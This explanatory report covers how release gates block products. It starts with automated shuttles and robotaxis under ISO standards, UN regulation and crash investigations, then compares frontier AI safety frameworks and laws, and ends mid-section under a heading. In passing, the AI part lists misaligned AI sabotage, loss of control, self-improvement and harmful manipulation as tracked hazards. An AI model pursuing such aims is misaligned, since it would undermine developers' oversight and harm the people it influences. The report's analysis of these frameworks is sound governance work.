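The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026 in two versions. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can write into national law and, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, apply through either self-certification or national approval. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which participating countries recognise each other's approvals.

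Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The forum's working party was still refining guidance on how to interpret the requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Until authorities agree on it, one might accept the comparison with human drivers at night that another rejects.

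European manufacturers can get approval for fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, can use it to approve small series of level 4 vehicles, which need no human fallback. According to the KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, the manufacturer first needs a certificate for its safety management system. An authority can therefore stop an application because of how the company manages safety, before anyone has examined a vehicle.

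In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the cars before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars on the market, investigate defects and order recalls. Most of the standards cover equipment such as brakes and lamps rather than how well an automated system drives. In 2024, NHTSA issued a standard that requires automatic emergency brakes on light vehicles to respond to pedestrians in darkness, but it gave carmakers until 2029 to comply. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless vehicles.

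In January 2026, the American representative said the United States intended to publish the draft global technical regulation for public comment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) emphasises that the draft takes a safety-case approach and does not prescribe a single performance metric. If the United States adopts the regulation, manufacturers may have to write a safety case and still certify their own vehicles.

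Approval lets someone outside the company ask for the night results before the shuttle carries passengers. With self-certification, those results can stay in the manufacturer's files until someone gets hurt. But the approving authority works largely from evidence that the manufacturer chose and produced, and it may have fewer experts. Approval is still worth the delay for a vehicle like this one, because pedestrians on a hospital campus never agreed to take part in its trial.

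### Four responses to the night results

The manufacturer can redesign the shuttle, perhaps by adding a thermal camera that detects body heat. The redesigned shuttle must then complete another 3,000 night approaches without a miss, and enough daytime tests to show that the new software has not made anything worse. Redesigning the shuttle deals with the cause but could take months.

A cheaper fix may be to drive more slowly, depending on why the shuttle failed to stop in time for the dummy. Suppose the scanner detected the dark coat, but only from 5 metres away. If the shuttle reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 6.6 metres to stop from 20 km/h and 2.4 metres from 10 km/h. A night speed limit of 10 km/h would prevent the collisions, though the hard braking might still knock over standing passengers. If the scanner never detected the coat, driving more slowly would only make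 the impact gentler.

The manufacturer could also narrow the operating domain, the conditions under which the shuttle may drive itself. ISO 21448 lists such functional restrictions alongside changes to the system. For example, the shuttle could run only in daylight or avoid the unlit road behind the laundry. The hospital could instead install lamps there, but the safety case would then depend on someone replacing them when they fail.

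A sentence in the manual limiting the shuttle to daylight is a weak restriction. ISO counts starting a system outside its specified domain as misuse, and it is easy to foresee a dispatcher sending out one last shuttle after sunset. A light sensor that keeps the shuttle parked when it is too dark would be better, and unlike a timetable, it would also respond to a dark afternoon storm. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) proposes defining the actual location of a deployment, because parts of the safety case depend on it. For example, another hospital with a tunnel on its route could not reuse the daylight argument without changes.

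A conditional release could allow daytime service now and use software to block night driving until the redesigned shuttle passes. If the manufacturer wanted to run at night with an attendant on board instead, it would need evidence that the attendant could spot the same dark coat and press the stop button in time, just as it would need evidence for a new camera.

The committee should refuse release if the hospital wants the shuttle only for the night shift, or if nobody can enforce the daylight restriction. Otherwise, daylight service with a working lock is the best choice. Patients get most of the benefit, and the night staff keep their minibus while the engineers work on the camera.

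### Signs of a gate that does not work

The clearest warning sign is a limit that changes after the results arrive. Suppose a manager sees the 12 misses and proposes a new limit of 1 in 150, citing human drivers. At 95% confidence, 12 misses in 3,000 mean a true miss rate of no more than about 1 in 154, so the new limit is just loose enough for the shuttle to pass. Teams sometimes have good reasons to change a criterion, for example if the dummy's coat absorbed laser light unlike any real fabric. They should then record the reason and run a new test, because the old results are certain to meet a limit chosen to fit them.

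Exceptions need the same care. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) concerns software agents, but its distinctions also work for vehicles.

| Decision | What it does | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Suspends a criterion for a limited scope and time | The night limit does not apply on one well-lit route until 31 March |
| Concession | Accepts a known defect in a specific case | One shuttle keeps a slightly misaligned scanner |
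| Dispensation | Changes the timing of an obligation but not its substance | The team may file a test report two weeks late |
| Residual-risk acceptance | Accepts the consequences without treating the failed test as a pass | A director accepts the night risk in writing |
| Deferral | Leaves the issue open and does not let the product advance | Night service waits |

Under this scheme, a gate that lets a product through on a waiver records the result as "waived", not "pass". Companies that record waivers as passes lose track of which limits their products meet. A waiver that has no expiry date or renews automatically is worse, since it permanently removes the limit for that product without anyone having to argue for the change.

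Other bad signs are an assessor whose manager is responsible for the launch date, an assessor who first sees the safety case in the final week, and a conditional acceptance with no one named to check the conditions. A record with no refusals is harder to interpret, because good engineers fix problems before the final review. It is more useful to ask which designs changed because of an assessor's finding. If nobody can name one, the assessor may only be checking that the documents exist.

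## How priorities changed between editions and after accidents

The shuttle's night results would not have blocked its release under ISO 26262 in 2012. The standard, then a year old, covered only malfunctions, and the scanner that missed the dark coat was working as designed. ISO has widened its rules several times since, and the same 12 collisions would now count against the shuttle under more than one document.

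### Six documents in date order

| Published | Document | What it covers | What it newly required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | ISO 26262, first edition | Malfunctions in passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes | Hazard ratings, and work to match them |
| 2018 | ISO 26262, second edition | Malfunctions in nearly all road vehicles | The same work for trucks, buses and motorcycles, and a process for safety anomalies |
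| 2019 | ISO/PAS 21448 | Insufficient performance and foreseeable misuse, mainly in driver assistance | Acceptance criteria for hazards that arise without a fault |
| 2022 | ISO 21448 | The same hazards at every level of automation | Watching for these hazards after release |
| 2024 | ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI, mainly machine learning | A safety argument for the AI, and work on its data |
| 2025 | ISO/TS 5083 | Level 3 and 4 driving systems as a whole | Acceptance criteria for the whole system |

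ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) left out "nominal performance" and gave adaptive cruise control as an example of a system whose performance it did not address. The drafters therefore knew that a fault-free system could perform badly and chose to leave that problem to other standards.

The second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covered more types of vehicle but the same kind of hazard. It also added the management of safety anomalies, which are unexpected conditions that could lead to harm. BSI explains that the guidance for motorcycles and semiconductors was first published as Publicly Available Specifications between the two editions. The shuttle's maker could have claimed that the 2011 edition did not apply because its vehicle was not a passenger car, but that argument would not have worked under the 2018 edition.

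The larger change came a month later, in January 2019, with the PAS on SOTIF. Its eight statements of objectives were binding, and the rest of its 54 pages was guidance. A company could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had met them. The obligation was light, but it made developers look for hazards in systems that had no faults, which ISO 26262 had never done.

ISO wrote the PAS for emergency braking and for driver assistance up to level 2, and warned that higher levels might need additional measures. In one of its examples, a car brakes because its radar detects manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans as obstacles. The engineers limit how long or how hard the car can brake, then remove every known false trigger except a drinks can moving in front of the car, which they accept because it is rare.

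One note in the PAS allows a developer to release a system that is worse than existing ones on a particular hazard if other risks fall enough to compensate. But another warns that a behaviour can be unacceptable even if it is very rare across the fleet, for instance if one structure always makes the car brake too hard. The 2022 standard extended this warning from problems with a specific vehicle to unreasonable risks for "specific road users".

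The full standard is 181 pages long, more than three times the length of the PAS. ISO extended it to all levels of automation and to vehicles that a remote operator assists, and added a definition of "insufficiency of specification". The most important addition for blocking a release was a clause on the operation phase, with a process for evaluating and resolving problems that appear in service. The PAS had placed no binding requirements on the developer after release.

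The 2019 PAS covered machine learning only in an informative annex. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), published as ISO/PAS 8800, covers it in a separate document, with requirements on datasets, development tools and retraining. It applies even where ISO 21448 does not, such as to an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. Suppose people in dark clothes appear in only 20 of the 100,000 recordings used to train the shuttle's scanner. SOTIF testing would find the resulting collisions, and the clause on data gives the team a reason to look for gaps in the recordings before testing the shuttle with dummies.

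ISO/PAS 8800 sets no limit on residual risk. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on what makes that risk acceptably low. Each project has to make its own argument that the risk is low enough. Hazard analysis is also outside the document's scope, so the list of hazards still comes from work under the older standards.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), replaced a 2020 Technical Report, a type of document that cannot contain requirements. The new document sets requirements for defining risk acceptance criteria, checking the design and operating the vehicles. It offers methods for choosing a criterion only as "example solutions", so developers must set a risk limit but can decide what it is. ISO also exempts systems that were in operation or under development before publication, which covers most of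 the robotaxis on the road in April 2025.

### What is under revision

The third edition of ISO 26262 is still a working draft. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, January 2024) gave the last quarter of 2027 as the expected publication date. ISO closed the comment period on a working draft of the vocabulary part on 3 March 2026. The text still has to pass the committee-draft and enquiry stages, so 2027 is possible but tight. The draft's scope is still limited to malfunctions.

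The second edition of ISO 21448 is also a working draft. ISO has marked two newer documents for revision: ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025, seven months after publishing it, and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. Two preliminary projects to replace ISO/PAS 8800 were abandoned, according to ISO, which gives no reason. Unless ISO replaces or converts the document, it will lapse by the end of 2030.

### A death in Tempe

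On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

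The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Firm braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 28 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

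The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting because false alarms were making the test cars brake unnecessarily. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The operator, who was supposed to be the backup, had been looking at her phone.

Uber's delay was meant to prevent braking without cause, the same hazard that the hospital shuttle has. The PAS example of the drinks can uses a similar remedy, limiting the brakes. That is reasonable when a driver is watching the road and can brake harder, but in a car that drives itself, it removes the only braking unless the operator is paying attention.

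The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Most of these findings match a kind of hazard that ISO now covers in production cars.

| What the NTSB found | Kind of hazard | Where ISO covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The software misclassified the pedestrian and lost her path | Insufficient performance | ISO/PAS 21448 (2019) |
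| The design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Insufficient specification | Defined in ISO 21448 (2022) |
| The operator was not watching the road | Foreseeable misuse | ISO/PAS 21448 (2019), for driver assistance |
| Uber managed the risks of its road tests badly | Safety during development | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) leaves it out |

### A fallback that did harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

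Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the collision for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic, which is a sensible response to a side impact. In the standards, this is an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition", a state meant to reduce risk when a vehicle can't complete its trip.

The standards already covered this kind of failure. ISO's 2019 release questions include whether the fallback state is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users. A developer could have applied that question to a person under the car, but only after thinking of that situation. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision.

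### Did accidents change the standards?

A crash can't have caused a project that was already under way, so the dates rule out some possible explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | A Tesla driver dies in Florida with the car's Autopilot on |
| March 2018 | Uber's test car kills Elaine Herzberg |
| January 2019 | ISO publishes the PAS on SOTIF |
| December 2020 | ISO publishes the forerunner of ISO/TS 5083 |
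| January 2021 | The draft of the full SOTIF standard goes to a ballot |
| June 2022 | ISO publishes the full standard |
| October 2023 | Cruise's robotaxi drags a pedestrian |
| January 2024 | Work on the third edition of ISO 26262 is just starting |

The 2018 Tempe crash does not explain why ISO took up insufficient performance. Winfried Wendorff had already presented a quantitative analysis under the name SOTIF at the Safetronic conference in 2017. The bibliography of the 2022 standard includes a 2012 conference paper by Fabris, Priddy and Harris on the severity of unintended deceleration.

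The Florida death is a better candidate. The Tesla drove into a truck crossing the road, and neither the driver nor the car braked. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, and noted that emergency brakes of that generation weren't designed to handle crossing traffic reliably. A driver-assistance system had thus played a part in a death while working as designed, which is the kind of hazard the PAS addresses. The crash may have made the work more urgent, but the 2012 paper shows that engineers had already been studying such hazards for years.

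The Tempe crash could have influenced the 2022 edition. Voting on the enquiry draft, ISO (2021), opened almost three years after the crash, and the additions on specification and higher automation fit the NTSB's findings. But the PAS had already said that its measures might not be enough for higher levels of automation, so the committee had a reason to extend it anyway. If the committee had been reacting mainly to Tempe, it would also have written rules for road tests, since Herzberg was killed during one. ISO 21448 instead covers series-production vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 calls safety during development "a key consideration" but does not cover it.

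Other bodies reacted more visibly. In April 2019, Ford, General Motors and Toyota set up the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium with SAE. Its first best-practice document, published that November, covered selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. SAE also revised J3018, its guidance on testing prototypes on public roads, in 2019 and 2020. J3018 dates from 2015, before the crash, but the timing and subject of the consortium's document and the J3018 revisions make the Tempe crash a likely influence on both.

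The October 2023 Cruise crash came too late to have prompted either of the newest documents. Three months after it, Ward listed both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 among the standards already emerging, and the forerunner of ISO/TS 5083 was three years old. The crash may have affected their wording. ISO/TS 5083, for example, has a subclause on managing crashes and incidents, but only comparing drafts from before and after the crash would show whether it influenced that subclause.

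ISO's routine review schedule could explain when the third edition of ISO 26262 started, although the timing also roughly fits a response to accidents. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and it closed its review of the management part in March 2024, a little over five years after the second edition.

### New technology and the law

New technology explains the choice of subjects better than accidents do. ISO 26262 depends on engineers being able to define the boundary of an item, such as the brakes or the steering. In newer cars, a few central computers run many functions at once, and Ward asks what the item is in such a car. He also describes pressure to reuse large existing programs, including Linux, that were not written to a car safety standard. In his slides, he presents these as challenges for the standard and mentions no accident.

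Technology explains the dates less well. Adaptive cruise control had been on sale for more than a decade when ISO excluded its performance in 2011, and it took eight more years for a document to cover hazards of that kind. ISO opened the PAS by citing a large recent increase in advanced functions, which suggests the committee acted only after these systems became common and took more control of the car.

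The PAS came before the law, so legal pressure can't explain it. When the United Nations adopted Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, in June 2020, the PAS was already 17 months old. The regulation required competence in the PAS, but it covered level 3 cars, and ISO had written the PAS mainly for levels 1 and 2. Carmakers and approval authorities therefore had a practical reason to want a standard that covered level 3 properly.

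ISO opened the ballot on that wider standard on 20 January 2021, two days before the regulation took effect. Drafting must have started well before then, but so had negotiations on the regulation, and carmakers followed both. BSI (2022) advertised the finished standard as a key part of vehicle approval and a possible way to comply with UN rules. BSI sells copies of the standard, so it had an interest in saying this, but the regulation supports the claim.

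The case for legal pressure as a cause is therefore strongest for the 2022 edition. New technology is a more convincing cause of the other documents. Accidents probably sped up some of the work and influenced details, but no accident clearly led to any of the six documents.

### California blocks one hazard

A regulator can react to an incident much faster than a committee can. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

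Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still blocked the hazard, but it let the cars keep running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

The two positions are compatible because the average contains very little information about closures. If a car passes a freeway closure once every 100,000 miles, only about 2,700 encounters would occur in 270 million miles. The cars could mishandle every one without affecting the 82%, as long as nobody was injured. The people most at risk are road workers and police officers on foot.

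Because of the restriction, some passengers will take a car with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's safety advantage also holds on freeways, a few of them will be hurt as a result. But the restriction covers only one type of road, and Waymo can fix the problem and test the fix on a closed track. California should lift the restriction once Waymo has shown that its cars reliably stop at closures and obey the police there, without waiting for another hundred million miles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of them still without a fix.

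Cruise had faced a much broader block three weeks after its crash, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended all its permits for driverless cars. The department cited both the safety of the vehicles and Cruise's alleged misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise disputed the department's account of what officials had been shown about the dragging. A narrow restriction works only if the regulator believes what the company tells it about the rest of the fleet, which may partly explain why Waymo could keep operating on city streets while Cruise could not.

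No ISO standard required either decision. ISO/TS 5083 would be the most relevant document for Waymo, but it exempts any parts of the system that were in use or development before April 2025.

### Trolley dilemmas

The trolley dilemma, in which a car can't avoid killing somebody and has to choose whom, is the hazard that the public debated most, but it has never blocked a release. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million decisions on such dilemmas online from people in 233 countries and territories. Most participants preferred to save more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The scope clauses of the six ISO documents don't mention the subject.

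Germany's ethics commission made positive risk balance influential with its 2017 report. In it, the commission concluded that a real choice between one life and another depends on the details of the situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission also rejected any choice based on age, sex or physical condition. Goodall has argued for moving the debate to how cars distribute small risks in ordinary traffic, which they do on every trip.

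A rule that favoured children over pensioners would also be hard to apply in practice. In the 5.6 seconds it had, Uber's software kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle and as a bicycle. The rule would require far better perception than that, when the car had already failed to avoid a crash. In most cases, better detection and earlier braking would prevent the dilemma, and engineers can test both.

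Even with perfect sensors, a committee would struggle to write the acceptance criterion. What counts as unreasonable risk depends on a society's moral concepts, and Awad and colleagues found that moral preferences differed between groups of countries. The preference for saving the young, for instance, was much weaker in some Asian countries. A carmaker that sold the same model worldwide would need either different software for each market or a rule that many customers rejected.

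ISO 21448 comes closest to the subject in a note on its definition of a scenario. According to the note, a scenario can include values, such as putting pedestrians' safety before avoiding monetary damage. That ranking could presumably go into a standard because hardly anyone would dispute it.

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires vehicles to give human life the highest priority. If a vehicle can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. This makes part of the dilemma a condition of approval, but only by banning certain software, without settling whom to save. A manufacturer can meet the condition by showing that the car's emergency manoeuvres don't use anyone's age or sex.

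## How frontier AI frameworks choose what blocks a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build them write their own rules, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. No committee has written an equivalent of ISO 26262 for these models. A framework names a few hazards, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for each. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, hold the model back, or at least explain why it is going ahead.

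*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with a frontier AI framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But these laws let each company decide much of what its framework contains, including most of the limits.

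A company can also change its framework much faster than a committee can change a standard. ISO has published two editions of ISO 26262 since 2011. Anthropic revised its policy four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) track similar hazards. They differ most in what happens after a model crosses a threshold.

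| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards tracked | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
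| Thresholds | Two for weapons, one for each other hazard | "High" and "Critical" for each hazard | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some hazards |
| What crossing one stops | Nothing automatically; the company must publish its reasons for going ahead | High: release, until safeguards are sufficient. Critical: further development as well | Release, until safeguards are sufficient; for AI research and misalignment, also high-risk internal use |
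| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Nobody outside Google, under the rules for accepting risk |

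"Misaligned" AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's board. OpenAI's framework describes the role of its Safety and Security Committee as "oversight", but the committee can also halt a release that the framework would allow, under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025.

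It is less clear who does the underlying work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (recounted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, summarises Google's rule as requiring an internal body to approve a documented safety case before any broad deployment. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the 2026 update overall but calls its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

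Under OpenAI's framework, a model that can find unknown flaws in a bank's well-protected systems and exploit them without human help has a Critical cyber capability. OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. If the model also reached Google's critical level for cyberattacks, Google would have to reduce the risk before releasing it to the public. Google could keep training the model and using it internally if the company judged that the weights, the files that contain the trained model, were secure enough. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its table of thresholds would not require the company to hold the model back, though its chief executive could still do so.

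As written, OpenAI's rule is the strictest of the three, but it is stricter about some hazards than others. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and at that level the framework's guidelines call only for stronger security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

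### How hazards enter and leave the lists

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for choosing hazards. It tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a threat serious enough to cause that harm. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

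OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its framework therefore doesn't cover a hazard that might kill 200 people, though OpenAI has other policies for lesser harms.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns autonomous replication from a threshold into a prompt for more testing | At the level it had set, the ability would not call for stronger safeguards |
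| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Rapid advances could outpace its ability to assess risks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion | It does not fit the definition of severe harm, and many of the remedies lie with society |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological threats to a research list | Nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information |
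| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | It can build on the company's research into how AI manipulates people |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds "tracked" levels | To spot less extreme risks sooner |

The nuclear decision shows how much the measurement criterion matters. OpenAI took nuclear risks off the main list partly because it couldn't test for them properly, even though it expected them to be substantially more severe than the related radiological risks and promised to prioritise research on them. Its models still refuse dangerous questions about weapons, but the framework no longer has a nuclear threshold that can block a release.

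OpenAI and Google reached opposite conclusions about manipulation within five months of each other. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by forbidding political manipulation in its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

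Google's approach to manipulation is better than OpenAI's, because a company that measures manipulation can improve its tests, even if they are bad at first. As OpenAI argues, a test before release can't reveal much about an influence campaign, which depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, but the same is true of cyberattacks, which OpenAI does test for. A manipulated election could also meet the criterion that a harm be impossible to remedy, because courts seldom order a rerun.

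The 2025 revision also dropped a simpler limit, OpenAI's earlier commitment not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Some experts praised the revision's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concern. Dropping the limit changed less than it might seem, because the old rule scored models with their safeguards in place, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could already pass. But the revision did replace a published grade, "medium", with a test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

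OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets three capability tiers for every category except manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Without tiers or a commitment to testing before release, it is hard to see how manipulation could block a model.

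### Redefining a threshold

Companies can also change the criteria for when a hazard counts. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated AI research. It now considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

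"Doubled" means that two years of progress happen in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together make training nine times as effective in a normal year. A doubled year would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), rather than 18.

Under the wording Anthropic adopted in July 2026, a model does not cross the threshold if it only keeps overall progress at its earlier pace. Suppose easy ideas are running out, and human researchers alone would now achieve a threefold improvement in a year, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools contribute as much as the people do, yet overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration.

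That definition is coherent, but outsiders will find it hard to check. Someone has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, and much of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### When competitors affect the limit

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. It would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy that separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

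Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research and no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying development if necessary. The promise doesn't cover the most awkward case, in which at least one close competitor is careless.

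Anthropic defends this by citing a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while a careless one continues, the careless one sets the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the newest models. The argument may be right about any single pause, but every developer can make it about every other, and each judges its rivals' safeguards from outside. Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

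OpenAI and Google also take competitors into account, for example if a rival releases a model that has hardly any safeguards and helps beginners make a known pathogen.

| Developer | What the rival's release allows |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may go ahead partly because its own model adds little risk, but must publish an analysis of the competition. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve |
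| OpenAI | It may reduce its safeguards if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | It may count the rival's weak safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk |

OpenAI's version limits reductions best, because it sets a floor above the rival's level. Even so, two companies that each stayed slightly above the other's last reduction could both end up well below where they started.

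### The four risks in the European code

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, rather than a standards committee, to write the drafts. These chairs and vice-chairs took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. Matthias Samwald, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on assessing risks, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical measures to reduce them. The companies that build the models also met the chairs in separate workshops. National bodies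 did not vote on the drafts, so a minority of them could not block one, as can happen at ISO.

| Hazard | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
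| Automated AI research | Listed | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Optional | Not among the four, but providers consider risks to fundamental rights |

Civil society groups objected to the change on discrimination. The Act partly supports the drafters, since it defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler software can discriminate, such as the recruitment tools that Alder and Birch sell, and the Act covers those tools under its high-risk rules. But if thousands of employers build their tools on the same general model, a bias in that model could spread to all those tools, and the employers would have difficulty finding it.

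Signatories have to assess all four listed risks and look for others. They define their own risk tiers, decide what level is acceptable, and may not release a model that exceeds it. This is close to the approach of prEN 18228, the draft European standard for high-risk AI, except that an outside authority can act on the result. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a provider, including any of the three companies, to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU, and to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

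### What California's law adds

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not let officials block a release. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is far lower than the threshold in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

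A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to avoid specific commitments, because a promise to halt training at a stated test score is easier to break than a promise to take appropriate measures.

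OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal documents separate from their better-known policies. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's SB 53. That framework's highest cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, but it omits the order to halt development, so California might have difficulty fining OpenAI for ignoring that order. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

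New York came closer to a rule that blocks models. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a limit similar to the one in ISO 26262. The legislature and the governor then agreed on amendments that made the act more like California's law.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

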